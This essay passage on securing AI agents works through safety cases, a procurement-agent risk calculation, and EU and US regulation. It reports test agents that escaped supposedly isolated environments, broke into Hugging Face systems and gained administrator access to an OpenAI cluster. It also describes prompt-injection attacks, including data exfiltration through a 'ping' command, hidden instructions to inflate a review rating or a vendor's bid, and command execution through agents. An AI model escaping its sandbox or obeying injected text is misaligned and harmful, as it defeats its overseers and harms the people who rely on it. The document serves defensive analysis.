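All these guarantees depend on the software around the model working as assumed. Dongol lists seven assumptions, including that every tool call goes through the monitor and that attackers cannot write to trusted sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives examples of systems where such assumptions failed. Claude Code, a programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could steal secrets by hiding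 them in the address that the agent looked up.

The paper also describes an incident during OpenAI's internal evaluations that involved no outside attacker. Agents in supposedly separate test environments communicated with one another and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The designers had blocked direct connections but missed an indirect one, so a proof that assumed complete isolation would not have described the actual system.

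For the procurement agent, the possible proofs are about particular actions.

| Claim | Can anyone prove it today? | What the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds $5,000 | Yes | Every payment goes through a tool that enforces the limit |
| The agent pays only accounts in the vendor register | Yes | The tool checks the register, and attackers cannot change it |
| An invoice cannot add a new kind of action to the plan | Yes | The interpreter works correctly, and the plan does not let the invoice choose among all the tools |
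| The model never follows hidden instructions | No | Nobody has a method that covers every possible text |
| The agent never pays a fraudulent invoice | No | Whether an invoice is honest depends on facts outside the computer |

The first three claims are about software that engineers can specify exactly. Engineers can inspect a payment tool and prove that it enforces a limit, but they cannot write an exact rule for recognizing fraud. A registered vendor could send an invoice for $4,000 worth of goods that it never delivered. Paying it would break none of the rules in the first three rows, but the company would still lose the money.

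## If robustness cannot be proved, what can a deployer show instead?

A company can prove that its payment tool enforces a limit, but it still has to explain why that limit and the other controls make the whole deployment safe enough. Engineers write that explanation as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government required them for offshore oil. Older safety rules often told companies which designs to use, so a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe.

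*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as having four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The argument is the reasoning for why the system meets the objective, and the evidence, such as test results or expert judgments, supports each step. The scope is the system, setting and safeguards that the conclusion covers. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them, so whoever writes the safety case has the burden of proof.

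Usually the developer writes the safety case, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. If an agent is dangerous mainly because of what it can access, it is better for the deployer to write the case. Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases for frontier AI partly because nobody yet knows which fixed rules would make it safe. They acknowledge that reviewing a safety case takes judgment, so a bad one may pass.

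### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

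Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper remedy, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could reach hot pipes. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base played no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

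Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing dangers instead of assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

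Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has deeper doubts about safety cases. She studied them after advising the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) to oppose basing American regulation on them. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she blamed many incorrect safety cases on confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and reviewers have the same bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that these criticisms echo the Nimrod findings.

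Leveson also doubts that governments can hire enough reviewers who understand every kind of argument a company might use. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Thousands of companies use AI agents, so a regulator could probably review safety cases only for the most dangerous uses.

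Evidence on whether safety cases work better than fixed rules is thin. Leveson's 2011 paper said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson's review of the paper called this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation, and Leveson herself warned against attributing differences in countries' accident rates to their style of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Paying the reviewer for each way they find to cause a larger loss than the safety case allows could counter this bias.

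### Proposals to repair safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In a typical safety case for frontier AI, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behavior. By contrast, an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Leveson and John Thomas likewise wrote of software in Communications of the ACM that safety "cannot be argued in or assured after the fact".

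Feakins and colleagues want developers to manage hazards from before training until they retire the model. Developers would log each hazard and try to eliminate it. If they couldn't, they would make it less likely or less harmful, then name someone to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. For example, a model may learn about biological weapons from its training data. If the developer couldn't remove all of that material, it would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record how much risk remained.

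Another problem is that a company renting a model cannot stop the developer from changing it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that updates a safety case whenever new test or monitoring results come in. It also proposes software to help government reviewers check that the safety case is complete and consistent, as well as a registry to store approved versions, and offers reusable templates for the arguments.

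Starting earlier would give engineers time to change a dangerous design, but they would still be gathering evidence about their own product. Automated checks might even add to the false assurance. According to Haddon-Cave, audits of British military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. Using a program to confirm that every claim has some evidence attached could repeat that mistake faster.

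### A safety case for the procurement agent

The company with the procurement agent can make a safety case that doesn't depend on the model's behavior by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model does. The safety case would have these parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | The expected yearly loss from attacks, including losses to vendors and employees, is less than the agent saves |
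| Argument | Even with an attacker in control, software limits and staff checks keep the loss small |
| Evidence | Inspection of the payment software, attempts to get around its limits, and drills for the staff |
| Scope | The listed tools, accounts and procedures, with any model |

Suppose the company first gives the agent broad access. The agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to $50,000 each, to any bank account, and open every contract in the archive. Staff compare payments with orders once a week. An attacker could take $1 million an hour and empty the company's $16 million account in 16 hours. If leaking the contracts of all 2,000 vendors cost another $4 million, the worst loss would be $20 million, the figure in the earlier cost calculation.

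The company then narrows the access:

- The agent can pay only accounts in the vendor register, up to $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day.
- An employee must approve larger payments, up to $100,000 each, after checking the order and bank details in records that the agent cannot change. The agent can request ten approvals per working day.
- The agent can open the contracts of only 25 vendors per day.
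- Every working day, a clerk compares the bank's own records with orders and deliveries.

Four days can pass between checks over a long weekend. In that time an attacker working with a dishonest registered vendor could take $200,000 in small payments. The attacker could also leak the contracts of 100 vendors, which would cost $200,000 at $2,000 per vendor.

Approvals are harder to count because people make mistakes, whereas the caps hold whether or not anyone is paying attention. Suppose the company sends its employees 300 forged requests as a drill and they approve none. It can then say with 95% confidence that they approve fewer than 1% of such forgeries. At a rate of 1%, the chance that they approve two or more of ten forged requests is about 0.4%, so the safety case allows for one mistake, costing $100,000. That allowance is the weakest number in the calculation, because an attacker may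 write better forgeries than the drill did, and an employee who misses one may miss the next for the same reason.

The worst loss is now $500,000, but the safety case still fails. With the extra work, the agent saves only $150,000 a year. The earlier example gave a 50% chance that a serious attack reaches the agent during the year. If there is at most one such attack a year and it always succeeds completely, the expected annual loss is $250,000, which is more than the agent saves.

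A small fix is to keep the payment tool and the archive locked each morning until the clerk has checked the previous day's payments. The agent then does nothing sensitive over the weekend, which cuts the attacker's time from four days to one.

| | Broad access | Narrow access, up to four days between checks | Narrow access, locked until checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments without approval | $16 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
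| Payments approved by mistake | None, since no approval is needed | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Leaked contracts | $4 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Worst loss | $20 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly saving | $200,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Break-even chance of compromise per year | 1% | 30% | 75% |

The expected loss falls to $100,000, which meets the objective. The company could reduce it further by splitting the agent into one that reads contracts and one that writes to vendors. But agents can pass private data to one another, so the safety case should not count the split until someone shows that contracts cannot get from the first agent to the second. If the company could show that, the worst loss would be $150,000.

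The result depends heavily on the clerk. If the clerk missed the fraud for five working days, small payments and leaked contracts alone would cost $500,000. The company could test the clerk by planting fake payments at random. If the clerk caught 60 in a row, the company could say with 95% confidence that the clerk misses fewer than about 5% of such payments. The clerk should also help write the safety case, since the people doing the work may know, for example, that two colleagues share a password to the vendor register.

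The safety case already assumes the worst about the model, so it remains valid if the developer replaces the model. But the developer has to redo the safety case after adding a tool or raising a limit.

### Two quick tests for dangerous access

Before a full analysis, a deployer can check whether an agent has a dangerous combination of access. In June 2025 Willison described one such combination as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. A prompt injection can make an agent with all three find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents that theft.

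The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it can miss an agent that only spends money. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. Meta says that until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check.

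| Version of the procurement agent | Has the lethal trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads quotations and contracts, and sends email | Yes | Yes |
| Reads quotations and makes payments, but sees no private data | No | Yes, because the payment system is sensitive |
| Reads contracts and makes payments, but sees no text from outsiders | No | No |
| Reads quotations and contracts, and only shows an employee a summary | No | No |

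Both tests ignore the size of the loss. An agent that can spend $50 a day might break the Rule of Two and do little harm. An agent can also pass and be dangerous. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do damage even without private data. Hidden routes, such as Claude Code's "ping" command, are another problem. Two agents that each pass may also have all three kinds of access between them if they exchange messages.

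### When the answer itself does the harm

An agent that only writes summaries can still mislead people who act on them. Rescorla gives the example of hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to rate a paper highly. Restricting the reviewer's tools would not help, because writing a rating is its job. A vendor could also hide text in a quotation to move its bid to the top of the procurement agent's ranking. An employee could still compare the prices before buying, but once an answer has taught someone how to make a weapon, no later check can undo that.

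For that kind of harm, the argument has to depend on how much effort an attack takes and how quickly the developer can detect and stop it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The objective is to keep the expected harm the model adds below a set threshold.

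The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, verifies users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its defenses every 24 hours. To measure the effort needed to beat these safeguards, experts write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Well-paid testers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long they take. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the recorded total for each ban.

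The developer then estimates the expected yearly harm as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after spending time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards make each level of success take longer to reach. Subtracting the harm expected without the model gives the harm that the model adds.

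Suppose ten people make an attempt each year, and each needs 100 answers from the model. Without safeguards, collecting them takes 20 days, and four of the ten persist that long. Getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, and only one of the ten persists for all 60. If 5% of those who get all the answers succeed, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.05 a year. If attackers would succeed 0.03 times a year without the model, the safeguarded model adds 0.02 a year, or one success every 50 years.

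Testing continues after release because someone may find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, and eliminate the extra 40 days. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with illustrative numbers, and the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The imagined developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk approach the threshold.

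This safety case works poorly if an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days, since a ban or a repair would then come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem and call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. A guess about how long attackers will persist can greatly change the result. If three of the ten attackers persisted for 60 days instead of one, the model would add 0.12 successes a year, six times as many.

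The comparison with a world without the model can also make the harm the model adds appear smaller even though nobody is safer. Rescorla points out that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from openly available models. As those models improve, attackers succeed more often without the developer's model, so the difference between the two worlds shrinks.

### Does the burden amount to a ban?

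Some critics object that nobody knows how to prove an AI model safe, so a literal duty to do so would stop AI altogether. They expect that a looser duty would lead to huge documents that only large companies can afford, or to proofs of narrow claims that have little to do with safety. The Nimrod safety case shows that the worry about paperwork is realistic. But the company with the procurement agent met its burden even while assuming that its model was completely compromised. The burden stops a deployment if the company can neither limit the harm to an acceptable level nor show that an attack would take too much time and effort.

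The AI Now Institute would keep agents out of many such uses. In 2026 Khlaaf and a colleague there, Boyan Milanov, demonstrated an attack on agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. When they asked the agents to check untrusted software for security problems, the attack let the researchers run their own commands on the user's computer. The agents' existing protections didn't stop it. AI Now advises organizations not to use agents in cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure. It also advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, reach security-critical systems or inform safety-critical decisions. It doesn't consider human oversight enough, because people under time pressure may approve requests without examining them properly.

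The demonstration is strong evidence against any claim that those agents were secure for that job. It is weaker evidence about an agent on an isolated computer with no passwords or network connection, where an attacker would gain little by making it run commands. Even there, a compromised agent could do harm through its answer alone, by reporting that malicious software was harmless. A security team could use the agent only to find flaws, which people can confirm, and never treat a clean report as evidence of safety.

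Avoiding agents also has a downside. Rescorla writes that AI is very effective at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and that the situation currently favors attackers. Defenders who gave up the same tools could fall further behind. This downside is smaller where existing methods already work well, as they may in a power station's control system.

Rescorla shares AI Now's view that nobody can fully secure these models, but considers AI too useful to abandon. However, AI's general usefulness is not a reason to connect a particular agent to a power station. In a July 2026 draft, Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious", as the procurement company's safety case does. Rescorla sets no limit on acceptable damage, so a deployer would still have to set its own objective. Rescorla also expects agents to need years of work before they are acceptably secure, so the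 deployer's agent might fail to meet that objective.

A deployer can also answer the objection by comparing agents with the people they replace, who make mistakes too. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of business email fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion. Lee and colleagues note that developers often evaluate AI against human or automated systems that nobody formally certified, so the claim becomes "no worse than baseline". The procurement company could test this by sending the same forged invoices to its clerks and its agent.

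An average error rate would not show whether errors happen together. Suppose each of 20 clerks has an independent 2% chance of paying a particular forged invoice for $5,000, while 20 copies of an agent have a 1% chance of all paying it and otherwise all reject it. If every clerk received the invoice, the company would lose $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000 if every agent did. But the agents could lose $100,000 at once, which would almost never happen with the clerks.

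Companies limit how much each clerk can spend and require a second signature for large payments, rather than asking clerks to prove that nobody can deceive them. This comparison supports giving AI agents similar limits. Individual limits would not be enough for 20 copies of an agent with the same weakness, so the company should also set a daily limit on their combined spending.

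## What do governments require today?

In December 2026, a company in the European Union or the United States can generally put a procurement agent into service without first showing any authority that the agent will withstand attack. Most of the rules that might require this cover other AI systems, have not taken effect, or are only advice. They also differ in who bears the burden of proof.

| Regime and status | Who must show what | To whom, and when | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
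|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider shows that its system resists attack | Mostly itself before release, then authorities on request | An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | The provider loses, if an authority asks |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products released after December 9, 2026) | An injured person shows a defect, damage and a link between them | A court, after the damage | National rules, or "likely" in very complex cases | The injured person loses, unless a presumption applies |
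| California's SB 53 (in force) | A large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks | The public and the state, before release | The developer's own framework | The release goes ahead |
| US rules for federal agencies (deadline passed in April 2026) | An agency shows that it has tested a high-impact system | Its own officials, before use | A list of practices with no pass mark | The officials decide |
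| Anthropic's draft bill (proposal) | The Commerce Department shows an imminent risk of mass harm | A judge, before release | Not public | The release probably goes ahead |
| Amodei's November plan (proposal) | Developers assess risks and admit outside testers | The government, before risky training | Not settled | Not settled |
| Montana's right to compute law (in force) | The state shows that a restriction is necessary | A court, after a challenge | A "compelling" interest | The restriction falls |
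| Five Eyes guidance (advice) | An organization satisfies itself | Itself, before and during use | None set | The agent keeps to low-risk tasks |

### The European duty to resist attack

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent on a rented model for its own use can therefore be both provider and deployer.

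A system's purpose determines whether the Act treats it as high-risk. One group, listed in Annex III, includes systems that screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness or help keep the electricity supply safe. The other is AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts "high-autonomy agents" among the Act's high-risk systems, but autonomy alone does not put a system in either group. An agent that only buys supplies and pays invoices is in neither, however much money it controls. It would normally become high-risk if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

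The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's defenses must cover inputs designed to make the model err.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act uses different terms from AI researchers. What researchers call adversarial robustness mostly comes under "cybersecurity" in the Act, while "robustness" there means resilience to unintentional errors and faults.

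### Who checks the provider's evidence

The provider has the burden of proof. It must put the system through a conformity assessment before release and, if an authority makes a reasoned request, show that the system complies (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*). The provider must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.

For most systems on the Annex III list, however, nobody outside the company examines that evidence before release. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the list's eight areas, including employment and critical infrastructure, assess their own systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring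 the system match that documentation.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied official standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product, which may or may not involve an outside assessor. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

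Self-assessment makes the burden of proof much lighter in practice. If an authority questions a hiring agent and the provider's tests are inconclusive, the provider has failed to demonstrate compliance, and it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the authority first needs a reason to ask, and it may not have one if no attacker has yet used a weakness.

Authorities also presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it meets a harmonised standard covering that requirement. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has accepted for this purpose. A system that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, can also count as meeting the cybersecurity duty. An authority that suspects such a system does not comply would have to overcome the presumption. For agents, the burden of proof will therefore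 depend largely on whether the standards require testing with adaptive attacks or allow a fixed test set.

### A later start and an exemption

The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the duties because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

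Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A hiring agent released in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15, while a similar one released a month later would have to comply. This gives companies a reason to release early, and it favors old products over new ones, as American chemicals law once did. Developers often replace their models, so the reach of the exemption depends largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if those systems would otherwise be exempt.

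The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. Before then, from January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazardous situation. This will cover factory robots whose safety functions depend on AI.

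### Gaps in Article 15

The largest gap Nolte and colleagues identify is in the standard of proof. Article 15 gives no number or test for an "appropriate" level of security. Another article lets a provider leave some risk in place if that risk is acceptable, which is realistic because no provider can anticipate every attack. But a provider and an authority could disagree about whether a 2% attack success rate is lawful.

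The wording may also require less protection against attacks than against accidents. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted a slightly lower standard for attacks because providers have less control over them. The difference is hard to justify for agents with sensitive access, because an attacker can target the same weakness every time.

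Systems must perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither term. Some variation is unavoidable, so a standard would have to specify how much is allowed. It would also have to specify how to treat old test results when the model changes.

Nolte and colleagues also warn that the choice of measurement can make a system look more robust than it is. Researchers often compare a system's accuracy on ordinary inputs with its accuracy under attack. Suppose a hiring agent reads 1,000 applications, ten of which contain forged qualifications, and normally judges all of them correctly. If hidden instructions make it accept all ten forgeries, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, although the share of forgeries it catches falls from 100% to zero. Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics but lets them choose which metrics to use.

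They interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. This would help locate weaknesses, but it could miss attacks that pass between components, as happened when separately protected CaMeL agents forwarded private data to an outsider. A good standard would also require tests of the whole system.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 alone, so these gaps remain for standards and Commission guidelines to fill.

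### European duties that already apply

Some European duties to protect models against attacks are already in force. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them with adversarial methods and provide "adequate" cybersecurity. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention the circumvention of safety measures, which includes jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues point out that these developers have no matching duty to make their models robust to accidents, and that developers of less capable general-purpose models have neither duty.

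A narrower rule, in effect since December 2, 2026, bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system made for other purposes is also banned if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. In effect, providers must make their systems resist jailbreaks aimed at this material. They don't have to stop every jailbreak, but they must correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

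The procurement agent is more likely to come under general data protection law, because it reads messages from identifiable people. The General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, and the organization in charge of the data must be able to show that it complies. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. It held that the breach did not by itself prove the agency's security inadequate, but that an organization sued for compensation must prove its security was appropriate. If an attacker stole employees' messages through the procurement agent, and the employees could show damage and its cause, the company would lose if its evidence of appropriate security were inconclusive.

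A deployer can meet such burdens only with information from the developer, and the Omnibus includes rules meant to make that information easier to get. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide. These rules would help a company like RobotCorp, which could not rely on Google DeepMind's safety case.

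### When a European court may presume a defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) concerns compensation after harm and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for a defective product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products released after that date.

The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

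- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies to complex products. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the injured person only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

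Suppose a family's home assistant reads an email with hidden instructions and deletes their photographs. The family cannot inspect the model, and experts may disagree about why it followed the instructions. Under the Directive, the family could win by showing that a defect was likely, unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If a defect contributed to the loss, the attacker's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the family. The manufacturer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult for a weakness as well known as prompt injection. It could instead argue that users are not entitled to expect an agent to resist every attack, a question courts have not yet settled.

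The presumption that applies when a product breaks a safety requirement will be of little use against high-risk AI at first, because the AI Act's main requirements don't apply until December 2027. The Directive also would not help the company whose procurement agent paid a criminal, because only individuals can claim, and they can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial losses. The Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including those against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025.

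### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved.

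The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons, so a jailbreak could fall under this definition, but an ordinary theft through a procurement agent would not.

The developer therefore has a burden of production, since it must supply evidence but does not have to persuade anyone before release. It also chooses the standard, because it writes the framework. If its evidence is inconclusive, it can disclose that and still release the model, provided its framework allows it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but would have to prove the violation in court. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

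*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. It argues that early rules may lock in bad policies, while delay may leave the public exposed. Developers have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The review says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

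Checking is the weaker part of SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the law doesn't require an independent audit or give the state power to approve a model. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to their review has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives the incident reports. All three organizations have a stake in the law, so the review isn't an outside assessment, though its arguments may still be right.

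### American rules for the government's own AI

Federal agencies must follow stricter rules for their own AI systems than Congress has set for private companies. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave agencies one year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that count as high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise in writing. It does not cover national security systems.

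Before using such a system, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official formally accepts the remaining risk. The agency must also monitor the system and train the people who oversee it. If the agency can't comply, it must stop using the system.

This default is restrictive but has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work, and limited pilot projects can be exempt. The memorandum also sets no maximum attack success rate. If testing leaves it unclear whether hidden text in an application could change someone's benefits, the agency that wants the system also decides whether the evidence is good enough.

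### Proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed a general law requiring private developers to prove their models are safe before release. The federal government has other tools, including the export controls it used in June 2026, but they were not designed as a system for approving models.

The proposed bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make leading developers admit outside evaluators into their development process. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports it. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behavior by themselves. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. Without that duty, evaluators would improve the evidence, but the developer would still decide what to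 do about it.

Anthropic drafted a bill in October that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). These figures are close to California's. Anthropic had not published the full text by late October, so the standard of proof is unknown. Neely, a consultant, expects the definitions and the burden of proof to matter more than the figures, and objects that a company drafting its own rules tends to choose a threshold it can meet.

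The party asking a court to act ordinarily has the burden of proof, so under this bill the release would probably go ahead if the evidence were inconclusive. The outcome could depend heavily on the wording of what the government must prove. Suppose the evidence shows a 10% chance that a release would lead to $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The government would lose if it had to show that the damage would probably happen, but it might win if it only had to show that a substantial risk probably existed. Stevens used the second test in the benzene case.

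The $1 billion damage threshold is far above the loss from one compromised procurement agent. Even at $20 million per company, an attack would have to succeed against 50 companies to reach it. That is conceivable when many companies rely on the same model, but a court would have to decide whether to add their losses together.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

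A fixed waiting period restricts the developer by default, but only until it expires. It gives testers time, but if their results are still inconclusive when it ends, the developer can proceed unless the law specifies otherwise. American drug law had the same weakness before 1962.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest companies shape regulation for their own benefit. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford tests that a smaller rival can't. Limiting the duties to developers of the most powerful models would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a new competitor would have to build such a model to catch up. Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, so a strong law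 is unlikely to pass soon.

### Laws that put the burden on the regulator

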